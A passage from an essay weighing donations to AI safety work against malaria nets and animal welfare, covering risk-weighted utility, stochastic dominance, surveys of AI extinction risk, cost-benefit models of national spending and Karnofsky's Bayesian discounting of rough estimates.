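Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) leaves the values alone and adjusts the probabilities. The rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes:

**risk-weighted value = worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)**

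Here *p* is the probability of the best outcome, and the function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². Charity B, with its 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, then scores 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1, and ranks below the charity that saves one person for certain.

As with the ceiling, the result depends heavily on what the person applies the rule to. If the outcomes are the lives that the donor's own money saves, the AI donation scores 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁴, or a millionth of a life, while the nets still score 2.5 lives.

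If the outcomes are whole futures for the world, the worst is extinction and the best is survival, which has a 90% chance. Squaring gives survival a weight of 0.81. Raising its probability by one in ten billion raises that weight by 1.8 in ten billion, so the donation is worth 18,000 lives. That is nearly double its value without squaring, even though squaring earlier made AI work look worthless. The nets save 2.5 lives in either future, so they still score 2.5.

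### Fear of a bad outcome and fear of making no difference

The two calculations correspond to two attitudes that people often confuse when they call themselves risk-averse. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares causes for donors, distinguishes them in *Causes and uncertainty*. A person who fears bad outcomes for the world cares most about avoiding the worst futures, so has an extra reason to work against extinction. A person who fears making no difference wants to avoid spending money that achieves nothing or does harm, so has a reason to prefer malaria nets.

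Fear of bad outcomes doesn't justify every long shot. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that humanity will ever settle other planets. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a small increase in that chance gets only a fiftieth of the weight that expected value gives it. Fear of bad outcomes favors preventing a likely disaster over pursuing a wonderful but unlikely future, so it gives more support to an argument based on the deaths of people now alive than to one based on 10⁵² digital minds.

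Rethink Priorities adds ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets whose probabilities are based on good evidence. This too counts against AI work, where the probabilities are mostly guesses.

Tarsney thinks that fear of making no difference is a mistake, because people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about their own part in it. This is hard to disagree with if the only aim is to make the world better, since it doesn't matter to a sick child or a future generation which donor helped them. Still, Rethink Priorities considers this fear common and underexplored, and a foundation that must account for other people's money may have better reasons for it than a private donor.

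### Rethink Priorities' twelve scenarios

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy worked out how much these attitudes change the ranking of causes. For existential risk, Duffy counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, so the results don't depend on an enormous future. Twelve scenarios describe what $100 million might do to the risk. They vary four inputs:

- the chance that the project affects the risk at all (20% or 90%);
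- the chance that any effect is a reduction and not an increase (55% or 90%);
- the size of the harm if the project backfires, which ranges from a tenth of the benefit of success to the whole of it;
- the reduction if the project succeeds, from 0.5 to 1,000 basis points per $1 billion. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

The expected reduction ranges from about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion in the first scenario to 567 in the eleventh. Duffy calls scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, 0.1 basis points, is lower than the figure for any of the twelve scenarios.

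Duffy compares these projects with bed nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two ways to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. He measures each in years of healthy human life, or the equivalent in animal welfare, per $1,000. The animal results depend heavily on how much a hen or a shrimp can suffer compared with a person, so Duffy calculates them with two sets of weights. A hen's range of welfare is 29% of a human's on average under Rethink Priorities' own weights, if hens are conscious, and 1% to 4% under the low weights.

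The table shows five of the scenarios. The brackets give the chance of any effect and the chance that an effect is good. The last four columns are Duffy's scores, converted from powers of ten and rounded. A negative number means the project is worse than doing nothing.

| Project | No risk aversion | Fear of no difference, Buchak's weights | Fear of no difference, second model | Strong ambiguity aversion | Fear of bad outcomes |
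|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 (20%, 55%) | 13 | −8 | −8 | −13 | 3 |
| Scenario 4 (90%, 90%) | 188 | 2 | 30 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 5 (90%, 55%) | 200 | −60 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Scenario 7 (90%, 90%) | 844 | −16 | 100 | 600 | 130 |
| Scenario 9 (20%, 55%) | 806 | −500 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Bed nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Hens, low weights | 73 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Hens, Rethink Priorities' weights | 1,132 | 800 | 600 | 600 | 1,300 |
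| Shrimp (less ammonia in water), Rethink Priorities' weights | 1,471 | 300 | 400 | 60 | 500 |

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, but the project in scenario 5 is much more likely to backfire. A person with no risk aversion would value them almost equally. Someone with a mild fear of making no difference would give a little to the project in scenario 4 and pay to stop the one in scenario 5. All seven scenarios with a 45% chance of backfiring are worse than doing nothing under both versions of this fear, even though Duffy sets it at a low level.

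Risk aversion hardly changes the estimated value of bed nets, because they almost certainly do some good. Without risk aversion, eight of the nine scenarios that Duffy doesn't call implausible beat bed nets. None beats them under the model with Buchak's weights, and three do under the second model, weighted-linear utility, which gives less weight to very large benefits. With Rethink Priorities' weights, the hen campaigns do even better, matching or beating all nine scenarios in every column.

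The ambiguity column is less strict. It credits a project for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would otherwise have occurred, and penalizes the chance that the project raised the risk or left it unchanged. Six of the nine scenarios still beat bed nets. This seems a fairer test of safety research, since installing a smoke alarm is worthwhile even if the house never catches fire.

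Some of the results are less stable than the table suggests. Scenario 7 has a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good, yet it is better than nothing under only one of the two versions of the fear of making no difference. Duffy writes that fear of bad outcomes raises the value of existential-risk work relative to the other causes. But compared with no risk aversion, fear of bad outcomes lowers scenario 7's score from 844 to about 130 and leaves the score for bed nets unchanged. The argument from Buchak's formula supports Duffy's claim better than these scores do.

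Duffy acknowledges that many inputs are guesses and that several favor existential-risk work. For instance, Duffy assumes that every project lowers the risk in expectation and that a backfire never does more harm than a success would do good. The short time horizon, however, counts against existential-risk work. Counting later generations would raise the positive scores, but projects that score below zero under Buchak's weights would stay below zero. Those weights depend only on probabilities, so multiplying every payoff by a million would also multiply a negative score by a million.

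### Tarsney's proposal

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to avoid relying on any special attitude to risk. The theory uses only stochastic dominance, the principle Wilkinson used against critics of fanaticism. One option dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2.

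Tarsney proposes that rational choice requires only avoiding dominated options. The theory looks far too permissive at first, because it lets someone refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death, since doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss.

As in Wilkinson's Egypt argument, that changes when the person cares about the world's total value and doesn't know how much there already is. Pick any target for the total:

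- The gamble helps if it wins and everything else falls short of the target by two lives or less.
- It hurts if it loses and everything else exceeds the target by less than one life.
- Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide.
- If the person's uncertainty covers billions of lives, totals that differ by two or three lives are almost equally probable. The gamble is then about twice as likely to help as to hurt.

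This holds for every target, so the gamble dominates doing nothing, and the person must take it.

Tarsney calculates how closely dominance agrees with expected value. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of some central figure, which is very little uncertainty about a whole universe. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Expected value favors the option when the chance of saving them is above 25%, and dominance requires choosing it when that chance is above 25.2%. If the option could instead save 2,000 people, the threshold is 0.025% for expected value and 0.3% for dominance, twelve times as high.

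The two rules differ because a payoff, however large, can't raise the chance of reaching a target by more than its own probability. Saving one life for certain raises that chance by the probability that everything else falls exactly one life short. If the middle half of a person's uncertainty covers a range of a billion lives, that probability is at most roughly one in a billion. A long shot with a probability well below that can't dominate saving the one life, whether its payoff is 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁵², so choosing it is permissible but never required.

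Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah to explain how distant planets could affect what a donor should do, an idea many people find odd. Methuselah is the only conscious being in the universe and must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will also later give him a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy and often in the thousands, the first option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, because the box may add unhappy years that offset them. The gamble now gives him a better chance of ending up with at least any given number of happy years, including 100. A donor who values all lives equally is in the same position, with the rest of the universe in place of the box.

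Like Wilkinson's argument, this one requires fat-tailed uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this condition is easy to satisfy, because nobody knows how large the universe is and because any credence in a fat-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution fat-tailed. The background must also be independent of the choice and its result, which is more doubtful. For example, whether digital minds can be conscious affects both the value of distant civilizations and the value of the future that a donor hopes to protect.

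Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects that the theory gives no ranking when neither option dominates, and calls this absurd. Sempere would keep expected value as the main rule and use dominance as a backup where expected values fail. Dominance does help in such cases. For example, a 1% chance and a 10% chance of the same infinite good have equal expected value, but the 10% chance dominates. Tarsney considers it an advantage that the theory doesn't rank extreme long shots, since most people think a donor may either take such a gamble or decline it.

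The argument still applies to people who reject Tarsney's full theory. Ordinary expected utility theory respects dominance, with or without a ceiling on value, and so does Buchak's rule when the outcomes are whole futures. Anyone who accepts one of these views and cares about the total must take the same gambles.

For the donor with $10,000, the sure option saves 2.5 lives, so the cutoff is roughly 2.5 divided by the width of the background uncertainty. If the width is a billion lives, the cutoff is one in 400 million. The AI donation's chance of one in ten billion is below that, so the donor may choose the nets. If the width is much more than 25 billion lives, the donor must choose AI work, provided that the one-in-ten-billion estimate is right. Tarsney treats a billion as a conservative minimum and expects the true figure to be much larger. Taking Bostrom's one-in-10²⁰ chance would stay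 optional, even against a single sure life, until the width approached 10²⁰ lives.

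## The probabilities are ordinary ones

Tarsney's cutoff matters only to someone who regards AI safety work as a long shot, and many people in the field don't see it that way. They think AI could kill everyone now alive, perhaps within a few decades, and that society can lower the risk. On this view, the case for acting doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or a huge future population, and AI safety has more in common with voting or aviation safety than with Pascal's mugging.

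### Elections and airliners

The comparison with politics comes from Robert Wiblin's blog post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. Wiblin puts the chance that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign changes the result at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. He has never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort.

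Wiblin guesses that a talented person who devotes a career to preventing a global catastrophe has a chance of success ten to a hundred times lower than the volunteer's. That puts it between one in a million and one in a billion. The payoff is far larger than that of any election, and Wiblin sees no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value. A probability cutoff could also imply that one person should reject a project but a group of 100 should go ahead with it, an odd result much like the one in Kosonen's rocket example.

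Aviation safety involves similarly small probabilities. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have at least two engines, pilots practice engine failures in simulators, and crews agree before takeoff how they will respond to one. One of these pre-takeoff briefings lowers the chance of a crash by much less than one in a million, yet people don't regard it as a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers likewise search for asteroids large enough to end civilization, although the chance of a collision is about one in a million to one in ten million per century.

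These examples make it hard to dismiss a project just because its chance of success is one in a million. But few donors to AI safety have even that much chance of making a difference. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it takes $100 million to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. At that rate, a donor who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of making a difference, a thousand times less than the least influential volunteer in Wiblin's range.

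The small probabilities in aviation and politics also have more evidence behind them than Wiblin's figure for a career. Airlines have records of millions of flights, and anyone can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results. Wiblin's figure is a guess, which readers of the post are asked to accept for the sake of brevity.

### Estimates of the baseline risk

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on who gives them, what counts as a catastrophe and the period they cover. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3% (cited in Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*), and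 the superforecasters' median was 0.38% (listed in Growiec and Prettner, 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*).

The best-known survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, which was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

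The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent expert forecasts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

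| Group and date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
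| Expert panel, mid-2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

The 25% comes from 59 people who mostly work on these risks, and people who think the danger is small rarely choose that work. The panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe less extreme than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the risk of a catastrophe of that size at 12% and the risk of extinction at 3%. If the same ratio held in 2026, the panel's 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2.5%.

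Medians also hide wide disagreement. The middle 90% of extinction forecasts in the tournament ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven answers of exactly zero. Language models' answers vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers probably add little evidence, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, which includes earlier estimates.

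Some estimates cover much shorter periods. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is one person's opinion, but it implies a risk per decade many times higher than most figures in the table.

Saeri and colleagues' own study estimated the risk of catastrophe, which they defined more broadly than extinction. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.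 The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level if organizations and governments took no new measures. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so we can infer little from these answers about the chance that everyone dies.

Growiec and Prettner show how a person might arrive at a figure for the baseline risk. They start with the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives (*p*₁), and then the chance that it takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂). If it does, its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), or they may begin well and later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct (*p*₄). The total is:

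**risk = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄**

Someone who has no idea and answers 50% each time gets a total of about 19%. Answering 20% for the first and 10% for the rest gives 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. A figure near 20% can therefore come from someone who has no idea as easily as from someone who is alarmed.

The formula also shows how work on one part of the problem affects the total. If research cuts the chance of bad initial goals from 50% to 40% for the person who answers 50% throughout, the total falls by only 1.25 percentage points, because some of the AI systems that start out well go wrong later.

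Even the superforecasters' figure is within the range of risks that people take seriously. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, which gives an American a roughly 0.12% risk of dying on the road per decade. People wear seat belts because of that risk, though a seat belt removes a large share of one person's risk rather than, like a donation, a tiny share of everyone's.

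### A high baseline and a stranger in an alley

People accused of falling for Pascal's mugging often cite a baseline risk of 5% or 10%, but the accusation is about the chance that their actions will make a difference. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to deflect it in exchange for your wallet. You say this sounds like a mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of impact is 50%. That reply should persuade nobody, because your doubt is about whether handing over the wallet will affect the asteroid at all.

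A donor or researcher likewise needs evidence that their own contribution lowers the risk by a reasonable amount. Some people offer as evidence that almost anyone in a rich country is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company, whose decisions may determine the outcome. But the number of introductions matters less than the chance that each one works. For example, if each of four people has a 10% chance of persuading the next, a message reaches the leader one time in 10,000, or one time in 100 million if each chance is 1%. The leader must then do something that prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

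One better reply from defenders of AI safety work is that many of them are discussing what society should do, not what one person should do. If a critic calls a national program to reduce AI risk a Pascal's mugging, a baseline risk of 10% is a good answer, provided the program could remove a substantial part of that risk. Most people would accept that a large government has some real influence over how companies build AI. It is much less safe to assume that an individual does.

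The other reply is that many small contributions can add up to a large change, as with Kosonen's rockets. For example, if 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million and their effects add, together they lower it by one percentage point.

This doesn't show that any real group has such an effect, or that the next person to join will contribute as much as the average member. The first researchers may already have taken the most useful projects.

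### Jones's model of national spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones leaves future generations out of the main calculation. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so sparing a person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

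In the model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on AI safety *x*. At the end of a period of several years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize

***u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V***

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit from consumption now, *V* is the value of the life that remains if no catastrophe happens, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at the best level when moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would bring no net gain. Economists call this the first-order condition:

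***u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V***

The left side is what the last dollar of consumption adds to well-being. The right side is how much one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Jones rearranges this to find *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

***s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones finds it plausible that this is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The benchmark risk is 1% over two decades. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones reads as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

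The full model allows for diminishing returns. Its baseline version assumes that the risk is 1% with no spending and that the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of that half. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then changes one input at a time. Each cell in the last two columns gives the changed input, followed by the optimal share of GDP to spend under the model.

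| Input | Baseline | Lower input | Higher input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: spend 8.3% | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |
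| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5: spend 16.9% | 20: spend 10.2% |

If the spending is assumed to be much more effective, the recommended amount falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed. If Jones also counts one future generation as large as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the recommended amount rises to 29.5%.

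Every result in the table is above 5%, which makes the conclusion look robust. But Jones also derives a condition under which the best level of spending is zero:

**ξ × *T* × WTP < 1**

ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, and *T* is the number of years of spending. WTP, the willingness to pay, is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, measured in years of GDP. The baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If ξ is five times lower, the product is 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. The same happens if money can remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%. The table stops at 20%, where the answer is still 5.9%, so a slightly wider range would have changed the conclusion.

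Jones also runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million sets of inputs. The initial risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the share removed by spending one year's GDP from 0% to 99%, with every value in each range equally likely. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8%.

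### Testing the effectiveness of spending

Effectiveness is the least supported input. Jones cites surveys for the risk and government figures for the value of a life, but no data for the effectiveness value of 0.01. If the true value were 0.001, the short calculation would give 0.18% instead of 1.8%. The simulation doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90% of the removable risk as 10% of it. In only about one run in a hundred does that spending remove less than 1%. Someone who thinks the effect could easily be a hundred times smaller than Jones's baseline would use a very different range and get many more results of zero.

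In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over the 0.01. Lashkari praises Jones for taking on the subject but questions what the money would buy. In the pandemic, the threat and the cost of responding to it were fairly clear. Many AI safety proposals would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so their cost includes benefits that people would lose or have to wait for. For comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, where the trends are more predictable.

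The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study provide a little evidence that precautions could work. They thought "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" would lower the five-year chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. This is a large effect, but it applies to the study's much broader kind of catastrophe. The researchers also did not define the efforts, so nobody can estimate their cost.

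Jones's baseline result has another problem. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American but costs $85,000 per person. The spending isn't worthwhile on these inputs, yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' GDP.

This appears to be because the model counts ten years of spending in calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, *T* drops out of the zero-spending condition. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the best level of spending is zero. It would probably also be zero in most of the simulated cases. The short calculation still holds in a weaker form, with 1.8% as the total for all ten years, which is about $1,000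 per person, or 0.18% a year.

If we replace Jones's 1% risk with the 5% median from the 2023 survey and change nothing else, the corrected model again supports heavy spending, roughly 8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, some spending is worthwhile if we count one future generation, as Jones does in the variation above. So in this model, spending is justified without counting future generations if we accept the researchers' median, but not if we accept Jones's cautious figure.

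A higher baseline risk can also weaken the case when part of the risk is unavoidable. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a chance of extinction each year makes people discount the future more, because they may not live to enjoy it. If that chance is 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 61% of its value. They conclude that the greater the threat, the smaller the incentive to invest in preventing it. But they treat the chance of extinction as fixed, so their argument applies best to dangers that the investment leaves in place. If spending removes a danger, people no longer have that reason to discount the future.

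### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case using the methods that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates of 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI over the next century, they derive a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade is then about 1%.

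They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
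- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the costs come at once and the benefits only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even on these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage in a democracy. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

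As with Jones, the uncertain input is how much the spending achieves. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining many worlds that fit what people know about our own, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, so 0.1 points leaves only a modest margin for error.

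The result also provides limited support for AI work in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, so a reader could accept the whole calculation and still think that the AI portion achieves nothing.

### Why a donor faces a different choice

A government can justify a safety measure that saves an American life for less than $7 million. A donor can save a life through GiveWell's programs for $3,500 to $5,500, more than a thousand times less. The donor also counts lives in every country, not just those of Americans. This makes AI work look better but, on the estimates above, not by enough to make up for the difference in cost.

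The table converts each estimate into the effect of $1 billion, assuming the effect is proportional to the money spent. For Jones, it uses the baseline inputs, the effect of the first dollars spent, and a US GDP of $29 trillion. The Shulman and Thornley rows are based on 5 billion deaths in a catastrophe, and the others on 8 billion.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Cost per expected life |
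|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure, all three risks | 1 in 80,000 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure, all three risks | 1 in 400,000 | $80,000 |
| Jones, baseline | 1 in 8.3 million | About $1 million |

All four cost more per life than GiveWell's most expensive listed program, even though Shulman and Thornley's measures pass the government's test. These costs are averages over large programs, so a donor who finds an unusually good project might do much better. Counting future generations would also change the comparison, but the argument would then depend on them.

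Governments can also do things that donors can't, such as requiring safety tests, blocking the release of a dangerous system or negotiating with other countries. A large reduction in risk may depend on these powers, and a donor can try to influence how a government uses them. Suppose a national program would lower the risk by one in 10,000, and a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of bringing it about. Leaving aside what taxpayers spend, the campaign saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the campaign's chance of success is one in 10,000, the cost rises to $125,000 per life, and the donor would save more lives in expectation by buying mosquito nets.

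## The estimates cannot be taken at face value

In the lobbying campaign example, the estimated cost of saving a life rose a hundredfold because one guess changed. Some critics think guesses like this are the main weakness of the case for AI risk work. They may accept expected-value reasoning, even when the probabilities are tiny, but they want to discount any estimate based on guesses before comparing it with GiveWell's figures. Some of them doubt that anyone can tell whether the work does more good than harm.

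### Karnofsky's adjustment

The best-known version of this argument is *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky criticizes people who multiply several rough guesses, admit that the result is unreliable, and act on it anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose such a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The calculation favors the research. Acting on such estimates also gives charities a reason to keep quiet about their results, since details could only lower a high estimate.

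Restaurant reviews show why estimates cannot be taken at face value. Few people would trust a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website, addressed this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. This gives a score of about 3.97 for three five-star reviews and 4.70 for 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

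The imaginary reviews work as a prior, which is what a person believes about an option before seeing the estimate. For charities, Karnofsky uses a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an average action scores 0 and most actions fall within a unit or two of it. An estimate *X* then arrives with an error variance of *s*². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances:

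**adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*s*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*s*²) = *X* ÷ (1 + *s*²)**

(Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.)

If an estimate is 10 and its typical error *s* is 0.5, the adjusted value is 8, so the donor can take the estimate almost literally. The adjusted value falls to 5 if the error is 1, and to 1 if the error is 3.

The second case assumes that the typical error is as large as the estimate itself, because large claims are often less precise than small ones. The formula then becomes *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²), which is just under 1/*X* when *X* is large, so a larger estimate gives a smaller result.

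| Estimate | Adjusted value if the error is always 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, a promise of 1,000 is worth less than a promise of 1, so Pascal's mugger weakens the offer by raising it. This discount is much harsher than the ones people usually apply. Someone who gave an estimate of one million a 99.99% chance of being worthless would still value it at 100, but under the formula it is worth about one millionth.

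Independent evidence can make a rough estimate more reliable. If nine estimates average 10 and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, averaging them reduces the error variance from 9 to 1 and raises the adjusted value from 1 to 5. Averaging probably helps less with estimates of what AI safety research achieves, because they are based on the same few guesses.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, and pointed out that this is an argument about how to calculate expected value, not about whether to maximize it. Amodei replied that the objection is practical but still very general. Expected value may be the right goal, he said, but explicit calculations often mislead because the numbers are too hard to work out. Karnofsky trusts the intuitions behind the argument more than the formula. That seems wise, since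 the result in the last column depends heavily on the bell curve, which Ord said was the wrong shape for Pascal's mugging.

### Priors with heavier tails

A bell curve gives extreme values almost no probability. Under Karnofsky's prior, an action ten units better than average should turn up about once in 10²³ tries. A person who believed this would dismiss nearly any evidence of an exceptional charity as a mistake. Yet smallpox vaccination probably did hundreds of times more good per dollar than typical charity.

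A very high estimate may mean that the option is very good or that the estimate contains a large error. If the prior is a bell curve, a large error soon becomes by far the more likely explanation as the estimate rises. If the prior is heavy-tailed (or fat-tailed), it remains plausible that the option is very good, so the estimate should be adjusted downward much less.

Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, calculates how much this matters. He uses log-normal priors, in which the orders of magnitude follow a bell curve, and Pareto priors, in which values become rarer by about the same factor with each doubling, however large they already are. The unit of value is the good done by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families. The table uses his narrowest log-normal prior and his heaviest-tailed Pareto prior.

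| Estimate before adjustment | Typical error, in orders of magnitude | Log-normal prior | Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (bed nets) | 0.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 (campaigns for farmed animals) | 0.8 | 16 | 2,700 |
| 20,000, with a rougher estimate | 2 | 1.8 | 45 |
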